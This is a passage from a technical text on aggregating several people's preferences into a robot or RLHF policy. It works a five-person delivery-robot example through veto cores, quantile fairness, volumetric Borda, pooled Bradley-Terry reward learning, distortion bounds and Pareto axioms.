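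$$F_i(d)=\frac{\operatorname{vol}\{x\in\mathcal O: J_i(x)\le J_i(d)\}}{\operatorname{vol}(\mathcal O)}.$$

A policy with a rank of 0.8 for a person is at least as good for them as 80% of all policies. Changing the scale or zero point of the person's rewards doesn't change which policies are in that 80%, so the rank stays the same.

If the robot chooses one route per delivery, the problem has a single state with three actions. The polytope is a triangle whose corners are the three routes, and each point in it gives the probabilities of taking A, B and C. All five people prefer B to C, so moving probability from C to B improves a policy for all of them, and the best policies lie on the edge between A and B. Let $p$ be the probability of A and $1-p$ that of B.

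Each member of group X expects $0.7+0.3p$ from this policy. The policies they like better form a small triangle at corner A. It extends a fraction $1-p$ of the way towards B and $0.3(1-p)$ of the way towards C, so it covers $0.3(1-p)^2$ of the whole. For group Y, the better policies form a triangle at corner B that extends a fraction $p$ of the way towards A and $3p$ towards C, as long as $p$ is at most a third. The ranks are therefore

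$$F_X=1-0.3(1-p)^2,\qquad F_Y=1-3p^2 .$$

For larger $p$, group Y's rank is $1.5(1-p)^2$. Group X ranks route A alone at the 100th percentile and route B alone at the 70th, while group Y ranks route B alone at the 100th percentile and route A alone at the bottom.

### Giving groups a share of the veto

Hervé Moulin's *proportional veto core*, from 1981, gives every group the power to veto a share of the options equal to its share of the people. A group blocks a policy if there is a set of other policies that all its members prefer to it, and the set's share of all policies is greater than one minus the group's share of the people. The core contains every policy that no group blocks. Building on work on federated learning, Alamdari and colleagues measure the set by volume and add a small margin $\epsilon$, which guarantees that the core isn't empty.

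Group Y has 40% of the people, so it can block any policy that its members like less than 60% of the triangle. Solving $1.5(1-p)^2=0.4$ shows that group Y blocks every mixture with more than about 48% of A. Group X can block a policy only if its members prefer at least 40% of the triangle to it. On the A–B edge, this share never exceeds 30%, so group X blocks nothing there. Ignoring the margin, the core is therefore every mixture of A and B with at most about 48% of A, which excludes the majority's favourite policy of A on every delivery.

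To find a policy in the core, people take turns removing the policies they like least from those that remain, with each person removing just under a fifth of the original volume. If group X goes first, group Y's cuts leave policies that use route B almost exclusively. If group Y goes first, the result is a mix with about 48% route A. Both results are in the core, but an owner who uses this procedure should know that the order of turns can substantially change the policy chosen.

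Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, found a different problem when they used the core to decide which options a group consents to. In one of their examples, almost everyone approves of almost all the options, yet nobody approves of the only option in the core. They propose asking people which options they find acceptable as well as how they rank them, and preventing anyone from helping to block an option they approve of.

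Even with that change, in all 60 test cases built from people's judgements about autonomous-vehicle dilemmas, the core included at least one policy that most voters disapproved of. Dong and colleagues therefore propose an *approval-weighted* version, in which a group's blocking power depends on its size relative to the number of people who approve of the option. If group X approved of a mixture and group Y didn't, group Y could block it whenever A's share exceeded a third, instead of 48%. An option also needs approval from at least half the voters. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) offers another approach, using a parameter to adjust the balance between majority power and minority protection. Computing the entire core for an infinite set of policies remains an open problem.

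### Quantile fairness and the 1/e guarantee

A policy is *$q$-quantile fair* if its rank is at least $q$ for everyone. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a policy with $q\ge 1/e$, or about 37%, always exists. They consider the centroid, which is the average of all the points in the polytope, and draw each person's slice of equally good policies through it. *Grünbaum's inequality* says that, in $\ell$ dimensions, any flat cut through the centroid of a convex shape leaves at least

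$$\left(\frac{\ell}{\ell+1}\right)^{\ell}\ge\frac1e$$

of the volume on each side. The centroid is therefore at least as good as 37% of policies for every person, however many people there are and whatever they want. Babichenko and colleagues had previously obtained half this figure for dividing up indivisible items, and only by assuming an unproved conjecture.

The triangle has two dimensions, so the guarantee is $(2/3)^2$, or 44%. The centroid takes each route a third of the time and is at about the 46th percentile for both groups. It is still a poor policy, because on a third of deliveries it takes a route that everybody likes less than B.

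The 37% guarantee can't be improved in general, but the example that Alamdari and colleagues use to show this needs a correction. In their example, each person values only one action, and no two people value the same one. With three people and three actions, a policy that mixes the actions evenly then has a rank of 5/9 for each person, not 4/9. The example works if each person instead dislikes a different action. Every policy takes some action at least a third of the time, and the policy's rank is at most 4/9 for the person who dislikes that action.

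The *max-quantile* rule looks for a policy that does as well as possible by the person whose rank is lowest. The method has three steps:

1. Pick a value of $q$ and find the reward that each person would need to have a rank of $q$.
2. Use linear programming to check whether some policy gives everybody at least that much.
3. If one does, try a higher $q$. Otherwise, try a lower one, and repeat until the range is narrow enough.

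In the building, raising $p$ helps group X and hurts group Y, so the lowest rank is highest when the two ranks are equal:

$$0.3(1-p)^2=3p^2\quad\Rightarrow\quad 1-p=\sqrt{10}\,p\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=\frac{1}{1+\sqrt{10}}\approx0.24 .$$

The robot takes A on 24% of deliveries and B on 76%, and everyone is at the 83rd percentile. The result would be the same if group X had 300 members, because the rule depends on which preferences are present, not on how many people hold them.

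### Approval, Borda and hard computations

Under *$\alpha$-approval*, a person approves of every policy whose rank is at least $\alpha$, and the policy with the most approvals wins. At $\alpha=0.8$, all five people approve of any mixture with between 18% and 26% of A. At $\alpha=0.9$, no policy satisfies both groups, so the winning policies are those the larger group approves of, which are the mixtures with at least 42% of A. At $\alpha=1$, people approve only of their best policy, so the rule is the same as plurality and A wins.

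The owner needs a way to choose among so many tied winners. Alamdari and colleagues suggest taking the policy with the highest total reward, but this reintroduces the problem of scale. At $\alpha=0.9$, the tie-break picks A on every delivery if it uses the hidden utilities, but on only 42% of deliveries if everyone's utilities are first rescaled to the same range. The max-quantile rule produces no tie in the building, because only one policy reaches the 83rd percentile for everyone.

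*Volumetric Borda* maximises the sum of everyone's ranks. For the three people in group X and the two in group Y, the sum is

$$3\big(1-0.3(1-p)^2\big)+2\big(1-3p^2\big)=5-0.9(1-p)^2-6p^2 .$$

The slope is zero when $1.8(1-p)=12p$, which gives $p\approx0.13$. Values of $p$ above a third score no higher, so this is the best mixture. The robot takes A on 13% of deliveries and B on 87%, which puts group X at the 77th percentile and group Y at the 95th. Ordinary Borda chose B alone, but adding a small share of A lowers group Y's rank very little while steadily raising group X's. Alamdari and colleagues also prove that any $q$-quantile fair policy gets at least a fraction $q$ of the best possible Borda score. Here the max-quantile policy gets 98% of it.

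These rules are harder to compute in general than for the triangle. Alamdari and colleagues prove that finding the plurality winner is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. In their proof, every state has two actions, each suiting a different person. Two people who want different actions in the same state can't both have their best policy, so the plurality winner is the best policy for the largest group of people with no such conflicts. Finding this group is a well-known problem that is hard even to approximate. For $\alpha$-approval, the winner is easy to compute when $\alpha$ is at most $1/e$, given a way to measure volumes, and NP-hard to compute when $\alpha$ is above $7/8$. Alamdari and colleagues suspect that volumetric Borda is also NP-hard, but this hasn't been proved.

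Standard optimisation software can handle moderate cases, because the approval problem needs only one yes-or-no variable per person. Randomised methods can estimate the volumes. With 243 states, six actions and ten people, sampling policies took up to two hours in 20 parallel processes, and each rule then took less than ten minutes. Alamdari and colleagues say that scaling beyond thousands of people, states or actions would need better algorithms.

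### The warehouse experiment

Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated inspection task with five warehouses. Each warehouse can be normal, risky or having an incident, and an inspector can monitor at most one at a time. Monitoring returns a warehouse to normal at a cost of 1. At each step, an unmonitored warehouse moves from normal to risky, or from risky to an incident, with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8.

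The simulated people care about different warehouses. An incident in a warehouse they care about lowers a person's utility by between 100 and 250, multiplied by a personal factor between 0.25 and the number of people. In one setting, five people each care about one warehouse, and in the other, ten people care about random subsets of the warehouses.

The researchers estimated each person's ranks from 500,000 random policies. To compare the rules, they range-normalised each person's reward over all policies and used two measures. The Gini index is 0 when everyone's score is equal and rises with inequality. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the scores here, and higher is better. The results are averages over ten simulated environments.

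| | Gini, five people | Nash welfare, five people | Gini, ten people | Nash welfare, ten people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |
| Volumetric Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| 90% approval | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| 80% approval | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| Egalitarian (helps the worst-off first) | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Utilitarian (highest total) | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |

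The utilitarian rule almost ignored one person, whereas max-quantile gave people similar scores. This equality had a drawback in the ten-person setting, where max-quantile had lower Nash welfare than Borda or either approval rule.

The comparison favours the scale-free rules because the utilitarian and egalitarian rules use rewards that include the personal factors, while the evaluation removes these factors before measuring fairness. If someone with a factor of 5 really has twenty times as much at stake as someone with a factor of 0.25, the inspector arguably should pay that person more attention. If the factors are only artefacts of how the robot learned the rewards, the evaluation is right to remove them. Adding up the rescaled rewards would have been a more informative alternative, but the comparison doesn't include it.

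In the building, which policy is more equal depends on how utility is measured. On range-normalised utilities, the Gini index is 0.004 for the max-quantile policy and 0.088 for always taking B. On the hidden scale, the figures are 0.24 and 0.18, so always taking B is more equal. The experiment shows that the scale-free rules equalise scores once everyone has the same range, but not that they equalise how well off people are.

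### What the robot has to know

Alamdari and colleagues assume that the robot has accurately recovered each person's ordering of all policies. This is demanding, because perfect choices don't reveal second choices. If the robot again gave group X the utilities 1, 0 and 0.7 for A, B and C, the max-quantile policy would take C about 98% of the time, even though all five people prefer B. The policy would appear to score at the 68th percentile for everybody, so the owner couldn't detect the error from the output.

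The method requires people's rankings of mixtures of the three routes, as well as of the routes themselves. If group X's utilities were 1, 0.01 and 0, the group would still rank the routes A, B, C, but the max-quantile share of A would rise from 24% to 37%. The result therefore depends on how strong each person's preferences are relative to their other preferences, but not on comparisons between people. The owner has to learn these relative strengths from how often people choose each option, or by asking them to compare mixtures, such as B every day against A on some days and C on others.

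Two lines of work reduce this requirement by learning directly from comparisons. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) give a procedure for finding an option in an approximate veto core without knowing anyone's full ranking. The procedure is to sample a set of options, repeatedly ask a randomly chosen person to strike out their least favourite of those that remain, and keep the last one. The paper applies it to written statements, but it would also apply to policies.

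The number of questions doesn't depend on the number of people, but it grows quickly with the precision required. For a margin of $\epsilon=0.1$ and 95% confidence, the formula calls for about 10,800 sampled options and almost as many strike-outs. If people only compare two options at a time, this requires about 58 million comparisons, too many for five people watching videos to obtain the worst-case guarantee. An owner could use far fewer samples without the guarantee, or let learned reward functions answer the questions, but those functions would again have to be right.

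*From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (2025) instead studies robots that learn a Borda winner from comparisons while they act. Its bounds on the total shortfall over $T$ rounds grow as $T^{2/3}$, ignoring slowly growing factors. At that rate, making the average shortfall ten times smaller would take roughly a thousand times as many rounds.

Rankings don't show how much each person has at stake, even when they are known perfectly. The max-quantile policy stays the same whether group Y's utilities are a hundredth or a hundred times those in the table. This protects everyone else from a person whose learned rewards happen to be large. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) finds that, in its models, doubling an agent's rewards doubles its contribution under rules that use magnitudes, while the contribution stays bounded under rules that use comparisons.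 But if an owner knows that the noise gives someone in group Y migraines, voting can't take this into account. Sen's range of exchange rates can use such a difference when there is good evidence for it.

### The volume depends on the description

Replacing counts with volumes also makes the result depend on how the engineer describes the robot's options. Suppose the robot can take route A along either side of the corridor, and nobody cares which. One engineer lists a single action for route A and another lists two. The second engineer's polytope is a tetrahedron with two corners for A, so a randomly drawn policy takes A more often. The same thing happens if an engineer lists B or C twice. The max-quantile policy changes each time:

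| How the engineer lists the routes | Share of A | Everyone's percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Each route once | 24% | 83 |
| Route A twice | 42% | 78 |
| Route B twice | 16% | 82 |
| Route C twice | 18% | 95 |

The five people's preferences are identical in all four rows. Even listing C twice changes how often the robot takes A, although the robot never takes C. It also raises everyone's percentile from 83 to 95, because the larger space contains more bad policies, even though group X is slightly worse off than before. Percentiles from different descriptions therefore aren't comparable. In a larger decision process, how finely the engineer divides the corridor into states can have similar effects.

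This dependence on the description is probably the most serious objection to the approach, because an engineer can settle how often the robot passes group Y's desks without realizing it. Chooi and colleagues make the decision explicit by replacing volume with a probability distribution over the options, which they say "must be carefully chosen to be broadly acceptable to the voters". One of their suggestions is to base the distribution on the voters themselves. For a robot, this could mean drawing a person at random and sampling the kind of policy they would demonstrate.

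They also argue that a rule shouldn't ignore duplicates altogether. Suppose that a language model produces 99 neutral statements, which voters regard as interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, a rule that treats the 99 as a single option will choose the insult. A rule that counts all 99 separately lets the minority block it as a fringe option. The argument is convincing when an option's frequency reflects how reasonable it is, but in an engineer's list of actions it may not.

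Other scale-free methods don't use volume. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) lets each person assign an equal share of the probability to their favourite option. The robot would take A on 60% of deliveries and B on 40%, and listing A twice would only let group X divide its share between two identical actions. But this approach deliberately doesn't look for compromises, and group Y would be at the 24th percentile of the original triangle, well below the 37% that quantile fairness guarantees.

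*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) computes a randomised policy that maximises the Nash product of people's expected utilities. If each person's worst route is given a utility of zero, this rule picks B on every delivery, however many times the engineer lists each route. The owner has to justify that choice of zero instead, and including a route so bad that nobody would take it can shift the zero and change the result.

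## What pooling everyone's comparisons does

Pooling people's comparisons can give a robot's owner a voting rule they didn't choose. The usual method is to combine everyone's comparisons without names and fit a single Bradley-Terry reward to them, as if one person had given all the answers. The robot then maximises that reward. Developers of language models do the same in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Most of the theory about pooling comes from work on RLHF, but it deals only with options and comparisons, so much of it also applies to robots.

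### Why the fitted reward follows the Borda count

Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of comparisons between $a$ and $b$ that $a$ wins, and suppose that every pair comes up equally often. Fitting chooses a reward $r_a$ for each option so as to minimise

$$-\sum_{a\neq b} p(a,b)\,\log\sigma(r_a-r_b),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. At the minimum, a small change in any $r_a$ makes no difference, which gives one equation for each option:

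$$\sum_{b\neq a}\sigma(r_a-r_b)=\sum_{b\neq a}p(a,b).$$

The left side is the sum of the win rates the fitted model predicts for $a$ against each other option, and the right side is the sum of the actual win rates. The model's predictions may be wrong for individual pairs, but the predicted total for each option must equal the actual total.

If $r_a$ is higher than $r_b$, the model predicts that $a$ beats $b$ and does better than $b$ against every other option. The predicted total for $a$ is then higher, and so is the actual total. The fitted rewards therefore rank the options by total win rate, which is the Borda count with people's mistakes included. *Distributional Preference Learning* proves this for answers from any mixture of people, as long as the model can give each option any reward.

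### More careful answers can change the winner

In the building, each of the five people answers equally often and everyone has the same $\beta$. The summed win rates are:

| | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta=1$ | 1.134 | 1.096 | 0.770 |
| $\beta=5$ | 1.267 | 1.268 | 0.465 |
| $\beta=20$ | 1.207 | 1.353 | 0.440 |
| No slips | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

The last row is the ordinary Borda score divided by five. Pooling picks A when people slip often and B when they slip rarely, switching at a $\beta$ of about 4.95. At $\beta=5$, an owner would need roughly eight million comparisons of each pair to tell the two routes apart.

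The winner changes because how often people slip depends on how strongly they prefer one option to the other. The logistic curve is nearly straight around its middle. At $\beta=1$, an extra 0.1 of utility adds about 2.5 percentage points to a win rate, almost regardless of whose utility it is, so adding up win rates comes close to adding up utilities. With C set to zero, the fitted rewards at $\beta=1$ are 0.49 for A and 0.44 for B, close to the true averages of 0.52 and 0.46 measured from C. At $\beta=20$, group X already picks A over B 99.8% of the time for a utility gap of 0.3, so the larger gap of 1.0 between A and C can barely raise the win rate. The win rates then reflect how many people prefer each option, but no longer how strongly they prefer it.

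An owner may be happy with B as a compromise, but it would be odd for the robot's route to depend on how tired people were when they watched the videos.

How often people slip is a fair measure of how strongly they prefer an option only if everyone is equally careful. If group X has $\beta=20$ and group Y has $\beta=1$, A wins by 1.549 to 1.041. If the $\beta$ values are swapped, B wins by 1.408 to 0.791. The utilities are the same in both cases, so the more careful group's preferred option wins. People who answer more questions also get more influence, and nobody can detect this if the data doesn't record who gave each answer.

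*Distributional Preference Learning* also gives conditions under which the pooled ranking does match average utility. People's deviations from the average must be independent across options and follow the same distribution for each option, with a mild restriction on its shape. The building doesn't meet these conditions, because group X's utility is 0.4 above the average for A, 0.16 above it for B and 0.08 below it for C.

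When people make no slips in their comparisons, an option's Borda count is the average of its percentiles in each person's ranking. If the options were policies drawn uniformly from the occupancy polytope, pooling would therefore rank them as volumetric Borda does. The ranking would then also depend on how an engineer describes the robot's actions.

Even when the list of options is fixed, how often each one is sampled can change the pooled ranking. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* extends the Borda result to comparisons in which the two options are independent draws from any distribution. An option's score is then an average of its win rates, weighted by how often each opponent is drawn. At $\beta=20$, pooling picks B only if C makes up more than about 22% of the draws in the videos. Otherwise it picks A, even though C's only role is as an opponent that all five people rank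 below B. The same paper checked how common such reversals are using 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, with rewards estimated for each political group. A change in sampling could alter the pooled ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136.

### Why no method can recover the average

A better method can't get average utility out of the same file. Suppose that everyone has $\beta=1$, that 20% of people prefer route A to route B by 4, and that the other 80% prefer B by 0.49. The first group picks A 98% of the time and the second picks it 38% of the time, so A wins

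$$0.2\times0.98+0.8\times0.38\approx 50\%$$

of the comparisons. Average utility favours A by 0.41. Now swap the labels, so that 20% strongly prefer B and 80% mildly prefer A. A still wins half the comparisons, but average utility favours B by 0.41. With a gap of 0.4917 instead of 0.49, the two populations produce exactly the same data.

Even if the owner knew the size of each group, they might still not know which route has the higher average, so this problem is different from failing to identify the groups. *Distributional Preference Learning* proves an impossibility of this kind for people who always choose the option they prefer. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves one for any choice model in which choice probabilities vary smoothly with utility. Given at least two options and two types of people, no method can reliably beat guessing at the ranking by average reward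 if it sees only anonymous comparisons and the number of comparisons it needs depends only on the average rewards.

One of the paper's proofs makes preferences stronger but gives them to fewer people, so that the averages stay the same. For example, preferences could be 100 times as strong but held by only 1% of people, with the other 99% indifferent. In the building with $\beta=1$, A's average would remain 0.06 above B's, but its share of the comparisons would fall from 51.5% to 50.1%. With preferences 1,000 times as strong and held by 0.1% of people, the share would be 50.01%. In the limit, the comparisons are coin flips, whatever the averages were. A method that still found the right ranking more often than chance would have to return that ranking more often than chance when given coin flips, and it can't do that for every ranking.

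The paper uses average utility as its target because people's choices don't determine the zero points of their utility functions. Among formulas that score an option using only people's utilities for that option, only weighted sums give a ranking that doesn't depend on those zero points.

Anonymous data can sometimes hint at disagreement. *Distributional Preference Learning* presents a method that estimates a spread of utilities for each option as well as a mean. On language-model data that mixed two criteria, the options themselves explained 53% of the variation, compared with 89% and 77% when the data covered one criterion at a time. A low figure is a reason to look for missing information. But the method can't detect disagreement from a 50–50 split between just two routes, as the example with swapped labels shows.

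### What annotator identities restore

If the file records which answers came from the same person, the owner can estimate how much the utility gap $g$ varies between people. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* uses this in a correction to the pooled model:

$$p(a,b)\approx\sigma(\bar g)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar g)\,\mathrm{Var}(g),$$

where $\bar g$ is the average gap and utilities are in units that make $\beta=1$. Ordinary pooling keeps only the first term. In a simulation with three types of people and 40 possible responses to each prompt, ordinary training favoured responses near the middle, while the optimal policy favoured those on either side. The corrected method moved towards the optimal policy, and making the correction stronger than the theory suggests brought it closer still.

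Two answers from each person are not always enough. In the example with swapped labels, a person asked twice has a 31% chance of picking A both times and a 31% chance of picking B both times, whichever group has the strong preference. Three answers do separate the two populations. When the minority strongly prefers A, a person has a 23% chance of picking A all three times and a 19% chance of picking B all three times, and these figures are reversed when the minority strongly prefers B.

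Richer data allow an exact method. Suppose that someone of every type answers each question. If $g_i$ is person $i$'s gap in favour of A over B, the Bradley-Terry model gives

$$\frac{P(\text{all pick A})}{P(\text{all pick B})}=\prod_i e^{\beta g_i}=e^{\beta\sum_i g_i}.$$

The unanimous answers therefore reveal the total gap. For the five people at $\beta=5$, the total gap is 0.3, so unanimous answers favour A by about 4.5 to 1. But the five agree on only 2.2% of questions, and the method discards the rest. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that, with more than three types, any loss function that trains a policy directly on such answers and finds the best policy in the limit must ignore every question on which people disagree. The practical alternative is to learn a reward for each person and average the rewards, which uses all the data but requires a model for each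 person or type.

Knowing who gave each answer doesn't solve the problem of scale. If people's $\beta$ values differ, the exponent becomes $\sum_i\beta_i g_i$, so the unanimous answers give the true total only if everyone is equally consistent.

### How much average utility pooling can lose

The dilution proof works only if preferences can be arbitrarily strong. If every utility lies between 0 and 1, a method can still pick the wrong option, but the loss is limited. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss. A method's *distortion* is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst possible population and with unlimited data. A distortion of 1 means that the method loses nothing. In the building at $\beta=20$, pooling picks B, with an average utility of 0.54, when A would give 0.60. The ratio there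 is 1.11, but it can be much higher in the worst case.

To find a limit that applies to every method, Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which one option is special. A small share $q$ of people give it a utility of 1 and give everything else 0. The rest give it 0 and give every other option a tiny utility $\varepsilon$. The special option wins exactly half of its comparisons if

$$q\big(\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12\big)=(1-q)\big(\sigma(\beta\varepsilon)-\tfrac12\big)\approx(1-q)\,\frac{\beta\varepsilon}{4}.$$

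Every comparison is then a coin flip on average, so no method can tell which option is special. With many options, a guess will almost certainly miss it. The special option's average utility is $q$ and the others' is $(1-q)\varepsilon$, so the ratio between them is

$$\frac{q}{(1-q)\varepsilon}\approx\frac{\beta/4}{\sigma(\beta)-\frac12}=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

No method can guarantee a lower distortion than this if each person answers only one question. If people answer several, the limit still applies to any rule under which an option that loses to all the others has at most a $1/m$ chance of being chosen, where $m$ is the number of options. Most reasonable voting rules meet that condition, but a method that uses patterns in each person's answers might not.

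A rule called the *maximal lottery* reaches the limit exactly. It assigns probabilities to the options so that no other assignment beats it on average in head-to-head comparisons. If one option beats every other, the lottery always picks it. In the building, A wins more than half of its pooled comparisons with both B and C at all three values of $\beta$, so the lottery picks A. When the options beat one another in a cycle, the lottery splits the probability among them. Suppose A beats B in 55% of comparisons, B beats C in 60%, and C beats A in 65%. The lottery then picks A with probability 1/3, B with probability 1/2 and C with probability 1/6, and each option wins exactly half the time against it.

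The proof draws two straight lines around the logistic curve. As a function of the utility gap, the curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is $\beta/4$. Its average slope between gaps of 0 and 1 is $\sigma(\beta)-\frac12$, or $s$ for short. For utilities between 0 and 1, every person's choice probabilities satisfy

$$\sigma\big(\beta(u(x)-u(y))\big)-\tfrac12\;\le\;\tfrac{\beta}{4}\,u(x)-s\,u(y).$$

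The right side is linear, so averaging over people replaces each utility with its average. Let $x$ be a draw from the maximal lottery and $y$ the option with the highest average utility. The lottery wins at least half of its comparisons with $y$, so the left side is at least zero on average. The highest average utility is therefore at most $(\beta/4)/s$ times the lottery's, which is the limit above.

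Pooling has a weaker guarantee. We know only that the Borda winner does at least as well as the best option against the options as a whole, so it may still lose to the best option head to head. The proof therefore has to compare both with the average of all the options, which uses the inequality twice and squares the ratio.

| $\beta$ | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee, reached by maximal lotteries | Upper bound proved for pooling |
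|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Pooling's exact worst case is still unknown. Gölz and colleagues prove that it exceeds that of maximal lotteries at every $\beta$ if there are at least three options, and that for large $\beta$ it lies between roughly $\beta$ and $\beta^2/4$.

If someone picks their worst option over their best 1% of the time, $\beta$ is about 4.6 and a maximal lottery loses at most a factor of 2.34. This seems tolerable for a worst case, especially since the bound doesn't depend on the number of options, $m$. A robot has so many possible policies that a bound that grew with $m$ would be of little use. In the classical setting, where people always choose the option they prefer, distortion grows at least as fast as $\sqrt m$ even for rules that randomise, and the Borda count's distortion is unbounded.

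The guarantee still assumes that everybody has the same $\beta$, and a good average can leave one group badly served.

### Keeping the robot close to a reference policy

Engineers often don't want the robot to stray far from a policy they already trust, such as one that it learned from demonstrations. RLHF usually measures the distance from this *reference policy* $\pi_0$ by the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*,

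$$D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_x\pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)},$$

which is zero if the two policies are identical and large if $\pi$ often does things that $\pi_0$ almost never does. With such a limit, the sensible benchmark is the best policy within it.

*Nash learning from human feedback*, a version of the maximal lottery, looks for a policy that no other policy within the limit beats on average. Gölz and colleagues show that this method keeps the same guarantee whichever reference policy the engineer chooses and however tight the limit is.

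Pooling can do far worse. In a version of their example, a large building has a lift, a ramp and a path through a courtyard. Almost everyone gives the lift a utility of 1, the ramp 0.1 and the courtyard 0, but two people in 10,000 give the courtyard 1 and the other two routes 0. Everyone has $\beta=10$, and the lift appears in the comparisons 25,000 times as often as either of the other routes. The ramp and the courtyard both lose to the lift nearly every time, but because of the few who prefer it, the courtyard wins slightly more often, in 0.025% of its comparisons with the lift against 0.022% for the ramp. The fitted reward therefore ranks the courtyard above the ramp.

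This wouldn't matter if the robot could take the lift. But suppose the reference policy uses the ramp and the courtyard equally often and almost never uses the lift, and the limit is $\log 2$. The robot can then move all its deliveries to the ramp or all to the courtyard, but it can hardly increase its use of the lift. Maximising the pooled reward sends it through the courtyard, with an average utility of 0.0002. The ramp would give 0.1, 500 times as much. In examples like this, the loss grows exponentially with $\beta$.

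The numbers are extreme, but a milder version could easily arise. If people mostly compare what the robot can do with something it can't, the reward fits those comparisons at the expense of the ones that matter. When the two options in a comparison are not drawn independently, so that some pairs come up more often than the options' own frequencies would imply, the distortion from pooling has no upper bound for any $\beta$. Nobody has yet established how large the distortion can get when the comparisons come from the reference policy itself, which is probably the most common case in practice.

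### Overruling a unanimous preference

Average utility is one standard for judging a pooled reward. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, use two others that don't require utilities:

- *Pareto optimality*: the result respects every unanimous preference, as Arrow's unanimity condition also requires.
- *Pairwise majority consistency*: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model is able to produce it, the result is that ranking.

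If the model can give each option any reward, pooling satisfies Pareto optimality, because an option that everyone prefers to another also has the higher total win rate. But pooling fails pairwise majority consistency. In the three-route example without slips, majorities rank A above B and both above C, but pooling puts B first.

Ge and colleagues show that pooling loses Pareto optimality too when the reward is a weighted sum of features, which they call *linear social choice*. Four runs of the delivery robot are enough for an example. Their features, measured relative to run R, are:

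| | Speed | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|
| Run P | 2 | 1 |
| Run Q | 1 | 1 |
| Run R | 0 | 0 |
| Run S | −0.01 | 0.005 |

Suppose 60% of people put a weight of 1 on speed and 3 on distance, so they rank the runs P, Q, S, R from best to worst. The other 40% put −1 on speed and ignore distance, so they rank them S, R, Q, P. Both groups prefer S to R, the first because of its extra distance and the second because of its lower speed. If people answer without mistakes and all pairs come up equally often, the pooled weights are about 0.19 for speed and 0.13 for distance. These weights rank R above S, even though everyone prefers S.

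The same two weights have to fit all six pairs. S ranks above R only if distance gets more than twice the weight of speed, but S and R are so similar that this pair has little effect on the fit. The large differences between P, Q and the other two runs determine the weights. Averaging the two groups' true weights gives 0.2 for speed and 1.8 for distance, which correctly ranks S above R.

Ge and colleagues prove that pooling fails both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency for a broad class of convex losses, including the Bradley-Terry loss, so switching to another loss in that class doesn't solve the problem. Fitting only the majority's choice on each pair restores pairwise majority consistency, but no rule that uses only majority choices can satisfy Pareto optimality in the linear setting.

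They therefore build a rule that satisfies both. It scores each option by how many others it beats by majority vote, then fills the ranking from the top. Each place goes to the highest-scoring remaining option that some set of weights can put there without contradicting the places already filled or any unanimous preference. Checking each candidate requires solving a small linear program. The rule ranks the four runs P, Q, S, R and puts A first among the three routes.

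Slips make unanimity hard to see. All five people in the building prefer B to C, but at $\beta=1$ they choose B in only 61% of their comparisons. An owner would first have to infer each person's ranking from that person's answers, which again requires knowing who gave each answer.

### Which assumptions hold for robot trajectories

Linear social choice carries over to robots most directly, because the feature-based reward $w^\top\phi(\xi)$ has the form that Ge and colleagues study, with each trajectory as an option. The failure of Pareto optimality therefore applies without further assumptions to trajectories that start from the same place.

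The Borda result transfers less well, because it requires that each option's reward can be set independently. A feature-based reward doesn't allow this, and a neural network allows it only approximately. The result also covers only the order of the rewards, while a robot adds rewards up over time and averages them over uncertain outcomes. If people compare short clips, the pooled rewards may rank the clips by Borda count, but summing those rewards over whole deliveries won't necessarily rank the deliveries by Borda count.

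Robots also often choose which pair of trajectories to show so that they learn as much as possible from each answer. The two trajectories are then not drawn independently, so neither the Borda result nor the upper bound on pooling's distortion applies. The guarantee for maximal lotteries holds for any fixed way of drawing pairs that gives every pair some chance of being shown, but it also does not cover robots that adapt their questions to earlier answers.

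The distortion guarantees of Gölz and colleagues apply to one decision at a time. However, their proof for Nash learning requires only a closed convex set of lotteries over options. If a robot has finitely many states and actions, starts from a fixed point, and can remember its past and randomise, its policies provide such a set, so the same argument applies to whole deliveries.

The $\beta$ in the formula applies to utilities on a scale from 0 for the worst possible option to 1 for the best. If each step is worth between 0 and 1 and a delivery lasts 100 steps, the total can range from 0 to 100, and rescaling it to 0–1 multiplies $\beta$ by 100. The guarantees are therefore better for short deliveries than for long ones, unless long videos make people less consistent.

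The amount of data needed is another obstacle. With $m$ equally frequent trajectories and $n$ people who each answer one question, the main error term in the guarantee for maximal lotteries is roughly proportional to $m/\sqrt n$. Doubling the number of trajectories requires about four times as many people to keep this term the same size, so a robot with thousands of possible trajectories would have to predict most comparisons from features instead of observing them.

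## Choosing between one shared policy and several

The methods so far produce one policy for all five people, whether they add up utilities, count votes or pool comparisons. But the robot could take route A when it carries a parcel for someone in group X and route B for someone in group Y. If people care only about their own deliveries, everyone then gets their favourite route. Total utility is $3\times1.0+2\times0.3=3.6$, against 3.0 for A, the best single route.

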